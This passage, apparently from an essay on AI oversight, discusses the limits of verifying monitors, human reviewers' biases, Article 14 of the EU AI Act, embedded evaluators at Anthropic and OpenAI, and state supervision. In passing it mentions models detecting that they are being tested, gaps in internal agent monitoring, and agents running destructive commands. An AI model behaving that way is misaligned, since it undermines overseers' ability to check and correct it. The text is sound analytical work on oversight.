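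A checker can also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by sometimes giving no answer. If it rejects every program it cannot verify, it can be right about everything it approves, though it will also reject some safe programs. Proof-carrying code works this way. A company that wants a safe broker can ask for one that is easier to verify.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Lean's small kernels, for example, check proofs that far more capable systems produced. Even where a supervisor does need to be general, Gumbau Mezquita's argument for the premise concerns only the range of computations the supervisor can perform. That argument doesn't show that the supervisor must rewrite itself, yet the proof about chains assumes that every supervisor does. The company can keep its monitor's weights fixed and test each new version before using it.

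These replies work best where someone can write down what "safe" means. Nobody has a specification for whether an agent did what the user wanted, so no small kernel can check it. A monitor with fixed weights may also fall behind the agent it watches. When a system does change, the new version acts unchecked if it starts work before its check finishes. The company can avoid this by keeping each new version idle until the check is complete.

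### Can anyone confirm a sharper supervisor?

Mahran's argument doesn't depend on self-modification or on demanding certainty about every program. It concerns what one party can learn about another by testing it:

1. A judge's verdict depends only on what the judge can distinguish. If two cases look the same to it, it must treat them the same way.
2. A system that makes all the judge's distinctions, and more besides, can behave as though it made only the judge's.
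3. A system that misses one of the judge's distinctions will fail a test that includes both cases and requires different answers.
4. Thorough testing can therefore rule out a supervisor that misses something the judge can see. It can confirm that a supervisor sees more than the judge only if the supervisor chooses to show it.

The first premise is close to Mason and Anand's lemma about stacked judges, but the premise concerns a judge's own ability to discriminate, regardless of the evidence the judge receives. The conclusion is awkward for nested oversight because the company wants a stronger supervisor to catch what it can't see itself. Suppose two versions of the bookkeeping program look the same to the engineers, but one contains a subtle fault that only a good monitor could detect. If a good monitor and a poor one both report no problem, the engineers can't tell which monitor is the good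 one.

The exception in the last premise matters because a good monitor can demonstrate a fault by naming an invoice for which the two versions produce different totals. The engineers can then run both versions and compare the totals, even though they would never have found that invoice themselves. The invoice is a certificate, like the list of seven invoices that matched a client's payment. It confirms that the monitor detected this fault, but not that it reported every fault it detected.

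Several limited judges can also compensate for one another's limits. In Mahran's example, a second judge reads only the reasoning and can't distinguish one final answer from another, but the two judges together can distinguish all twenty kinds of solution. They do better together because they see different things, so copies of the same judge would add nothing. The evidence on panels suggests that models from different suppliers may add less than one would hope.

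A more basic objection is that making distinctions isn't the same as doing a job well. By Mahran's definition, any system that can copy its input exactly distinguishes every input from every other, even if it understands none of them. He says his results limit what tests can show about discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. He also treats distinctions as all or nothing, though a real model's ability to tell two cases apart is often a matter of degree.

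For a supervisor, the company mainly wants to show that an ability is present, which tests do well. The argument is much more damaging to trust based on weakness, where the company has to show that an ability is absent.

The company can even test the monitor on faults that its reviewers would never spot. One engineer can plant such a fault, as Ann did with the till, record where it is, and see whether the monitor reports it. This works for any fault that somebody at the company knows how to make.

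## The people and institutions at the end of the chain

An engineer who plants a fault to test the monitor has already decided what counts as a fault. Someone at the bookkeeping company has decided that customers' bills must add up and how many bad deployments the company can tolerate. No check can make these decisions, because a check only compares what the agent did with a standard that somebody chose. This suggests that trust ends in people, who do several jobs at the end of the chain, some much better than others.

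### Where human judgment enters

Li and colleagues use the word *anchor* for any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system. They argue that human judgment is an "ineliminable" requirement for AI systems that serve human purposes. Part of their case rests on their proof about monitors that all read the same incomplete record. The proof shows that such monitors need outside evidence, but that evidence need not come from a person. For example, a program can search the literature to check whether a cited work exists.

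The need for people comes from a different premise, that the system is supposed to serve human purposes. If so, some person or institution must, almost by definition, have the authority to set and revise its goal. This doesn't imply that a person must watch the agent work.

Li and colleagues accept this, and much of their paper concerns where to put the anchors. When the agent matches payments to invoices, people can specify what counts as a correct match and examine the small checking program beforehand, so they need to do very little during the run. When it sorts customers' emails by topic, people can audit a sample. Long tasks need checks along the way and before any irreversible step. The owner still decides what the product should do, though the agent may advise. Some decisions, such as a medical sign-off, need a named person because the rules require one.

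For long tasks, they calculate how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least p when the earlier steps were right, a stretch of L steps is entirely right with probability at least p^L. With p = 0.95, a company that wants at least an even chance of an error-free stretch can allow 13 steps, since 0.95^13 is about 0.51. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check repairs an existing error with probability at least q, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most

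1 − (p^L + (1 − p^L)q)^8.

The limit depends heavily on the quality of the check. Li and colleagues use q = 0.99 as an illustration, which gives a limit of 3.8%. With q = 0.9, the limit is 33%. About 14% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, and q = 0.14 gives a limit of 99%, which guarantees practically nothing. This last figure is only a rough comparison, because refusing one command isn't the same as repairing an error.

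### Three jobs for a person

A person can set an AI agent's goal, detect its errors, or answer for the outcome. Companies often give all three jobs to one approver, although each job has different requirements.

| Job | What the person needs | A sign that it is going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Authority, and a clear idea of what they want | The agent does as they asked and they dislike the result |
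| Detecting errors | Time, skill and evidence beyond the agent's own report | They approve planted faults |
| Answering for the outcome | The power to refuse or stop, and something to lose | They take the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented |

Evidence that people do one of these jobs badly has little bearing on the others. The testers who accepted a dangerous command were poor detectors, but that is no reason to let the agent choose what the software is for or to make it answer for the damage. Li and colleagues recount a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. The airline had to answer for the chatbot's statement whether or not any employee had read it.

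The opposite mistake is to appoint someone as a detector because the company needs somebody to blame. Researchers call such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If the bookkeeping company gives its approver 40 deployments a day, and each takes half an hour to read properly, the approver has 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day. The manager who set that workload is a better person to hold responsible for what gets through.

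### Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under the article, they should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and overlook evidence against it. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

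Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Companies may therefore have to comply later than the 2024 text says.

A coding agent for bookkeeping software probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the article's list is still a useful test. The company's approver can refuse a deployment, but may lack the time or evidence to know when to do so. Li and colleagues point out that the article's requirements depend on overseers actually having the necessary information and powers. They also cite research by Ben Green, who criticised rules that require people to oversee government algorithms without evidence that people can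 do it. It's much harder to legislate for an overseer recognising when to stop a system than to require a stop button.

### How well people check AI

The approval figures from Claude Code show that an approval may be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose one deployment in 100 is dangerous, and the approver passes 98% of the harmless ones. If the approver also passes 86% of the dangerous ones, roughly as the testers did, an approval lowers the chance that a deployment is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%. An approver who passed only 10% of the dangerous ones would lower it to about 0.1%.

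Even people who pay attention and make an effort may suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested reviewers who knew that a model was right most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 people recruited online used GPT-4 to help them answer difficult two-choice questions. The researchers chose questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. Participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

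Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage, presumably because it also led some people away from right answers. In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and researched them online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even though they had access to evidence from outside the model, which a second reader of the agent's report often lacks.

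Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who kept talking to the model after the first exchange were less likely to answer correctly. People may have succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

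Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This makes deferring to them more sensible on average, but probably also makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

A wider review of 106 experiments, which both Recchia and Li cite, found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The pairs tended to lose accuracy on decisions and gain on creative work. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both. The overall loss isn't inevitable, since it disappeared when the reviewers counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

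A reviewer can make a model's results worse. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 two-way questions correctly, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers at random. On average the reviewer corrects 5 mistakes and spoils 15 right answers, which leaves 65 correct. Reversals help only if more than half of them fall on wrong answers.

An approver who can only refuse is in a better position, because a mistaken refusal delays a deployment, while a mistaken approval may ruin a customer's accounts. Even an approver who catches a third of the dangerous deployments may therefore be worth having, provided the other layers remain as strict. It makes sense to reserve that person's attention for the few deployments that would be hardest to undo. Li and colleagues note Google's report that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. No company can expect people to read everything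 closely at that volume.

### Who controls the controls

At the bookkeeping company, whoever can rewrite the monitor's instructions, the broker's rules or the program that keeps the log can disable those checks for every later deployment, so these powers matter more than any single approval. The company should ask whether anyone could use one of them alone and secretly. At LiteLLM, the account owner's token could remove the rule that required two approvals.

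Any engineer should be able to stop the agent, since a mistaken stop usually delays work by only a few hours. Restarting it could require two people, because someone in a hurry may restart it before anyone understands what went wrong.

The same questions are harder to settle at a company that develops AI models, because the company trains the model, writes the monitor's rules, stores the logs and profits from the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, the written arguments used in nuclear and railway regulation. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

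Thirty-five seconds is fast for a large organisation, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A halt can limit how long a harmful run continues, but it cannot replace a sandbox. It also starts only when somebody orders it, and that person depends on the monitoring to know that something is wrong. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR reported gaps in that monitoring. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it has since extended the monitoring's coverage.

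Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But each company decided for itself when to slow down and can decide when to speed up again. The public also has to take each company's word for its reasons, unless an outsider can check them.

### Letting outsiders in

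Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, and it may detect that it is being tested. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal these risks.

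On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and office space. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

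A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes other terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
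|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Six people for four months, on agreed topics; they must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | No company veto | Two public reports; nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
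| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose that it did, and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI can remove non-public information; a board committee receives the full version |
| Delay | METR published its first assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI sees the report first and can request a delay |

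OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She thinks such conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

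The rule about employees' statements could matter a great deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can't publish the claim. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would know that something was missing but not what it was.

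METR's arrangement with OpenAI appears stronger in one respect, because METR is to set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since it will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

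### What a redacted report asks of its reader

The first large test of these arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

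METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

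A reader who accepts the conclusions trusts Anthropic to have supplied complete and accurate data and METR to have interpreted it well, although METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reader also has to trust that the redactions protected trade secrets and did not hide embarrassing facts. METR's right to disclose redactions helps here, because METR could complain if they made the report misleading. That right doesn't help if the data was incomplete or inaccurate, and a second evaluator who read the same files would share any gap in them.

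In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Even so, the public has learned things through this arrangement that it wouldn't otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and considered it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic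 risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier risk report in May for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR would probably not have published either review if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

Pressure on evaluators may still increase when a developer has more to hide. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious problem, and that an evaluator would give a sound developer a clean report 95% of the time. If the evaluator would miss or omit a serious problem 10% of the time, a clean report should lower the readers' estimate to 2.6%. If fear of losing access raised that 10% to 50%, their estimate should fall only to about 12%. Readers can't tell which kind of evaluator wrote the report, so even an honest evaluator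 loses credibility if the developer can end its access.

Financial and social ties to AI companies raise similar doubts. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the organization received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These disclosures let readers judge the risk of bias but don't remove it.

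Evaluators must also keep a developer's secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an evaluator with deep access becomes part of the trusted computing base for the secrecy of whatever it can read. Working on the developer's own equipment limits how much information leaves the developer.

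### Bank examiners and auditors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that social ties like METR's would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company.

American bank examiners have legal authority over banks that METR doesn't have over Anthropic. Examiners can demand records, and lying to them is a crime. Their agencies can fine a bank, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice. METR can't fine Anthropic, and Anthropic could ask METR's staff to leave.

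Bank examination is more secretive than METR's work. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential. Depositors never see the evidence and usually don't see the conclusions either. They can accept this more easily than METR's readers can, because the people who see the evidence can act on it. METR's readers get conclusions without most of the evidence, from an organisation that can't make the company do anything. METR's influence comes mainly from publicity, so redactions weaken METR more than secrecy weakens an examiner.

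Financial auditors, like evaluators, also depend on the company they examine. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, which is a worse conflict of interest than an evaluator's free use of a model. Auditors work to published standards, investors can sue them, and a regulator can bar them from practice, all of which offset this conflict. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created a board to inspect audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees that board, Congress oversees the Commission, and voters choose Congress, much as Hurwicz described.

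Neither system is reliable enough to copy without thought. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had been too slow to use their legal powers to make it fix them.

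AI evaluators also lack the kind of agreed standards that auditors have long had, such as rules for recording revenue. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. With an examiner's powers, METR could demand any document, but those powers wouldn't give it a way to determine what level of risk the documents showed.

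### State supervision

The case for state supervision starts with powers that a voluntary evaluator lacks. A law could compel developers to give access and bar them from withdrawing it after a bad report. Officials with a legal duty of secrecy could read evidence that a developer keeps from competitors. A regulator could order a halt and impose the same rule on every developer in its country, so a cautious company wouldn't fall behind the others by pausing. At present, much depends on promises, such as the pledge by Anthropic and other companies, under a White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. White's letter points to Amodei's proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

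One objection to relying on a regulator is *capture*, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the developers or may hope to. Large developers might also support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Higher pay for inspectors would help, as would a waiting period before they can join a developer, but higher pay would strain the regulator's budget and a waiting period would make recruiting harder.

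A second difficulty is that a government could classify what its inspectors find, and the public would then know less than it learns from METR's redacted reports. Legislators could prevent this by requiring inspectors to publish their conclusions and protecting private evaluators' right to publish their own. If officials and evaluators disagreed in public, readers would learn more than they would from either alone.

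The most serious objection is concentration of power. An agency that could enter every developer's systems and stop any run would be part of every developer's trusted computing base. An intruder in the agency might steal several companies' secrets. A government could threaten a halt to punish a developer that refused to help with surveillance, or demand powerful models for its own use. Yet leaving supervision to the developers also concentrates power, in companies run by unelected executives.

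The state can have some powers over a developer without having all of them. The bookkeeping company lets its monitor read what it needs and refuse deployments, but doesn't give it the key. Similarly, a law could let inspectors examine a developer's systems and order a temporary halt, which a court would review within days, but forbid them to copy a model's weights or direct its use. The drawback is that inspectors would have to run their tests on the developer's computers, and would need some way to confirm that the model they were testing was the one the developer actually used.
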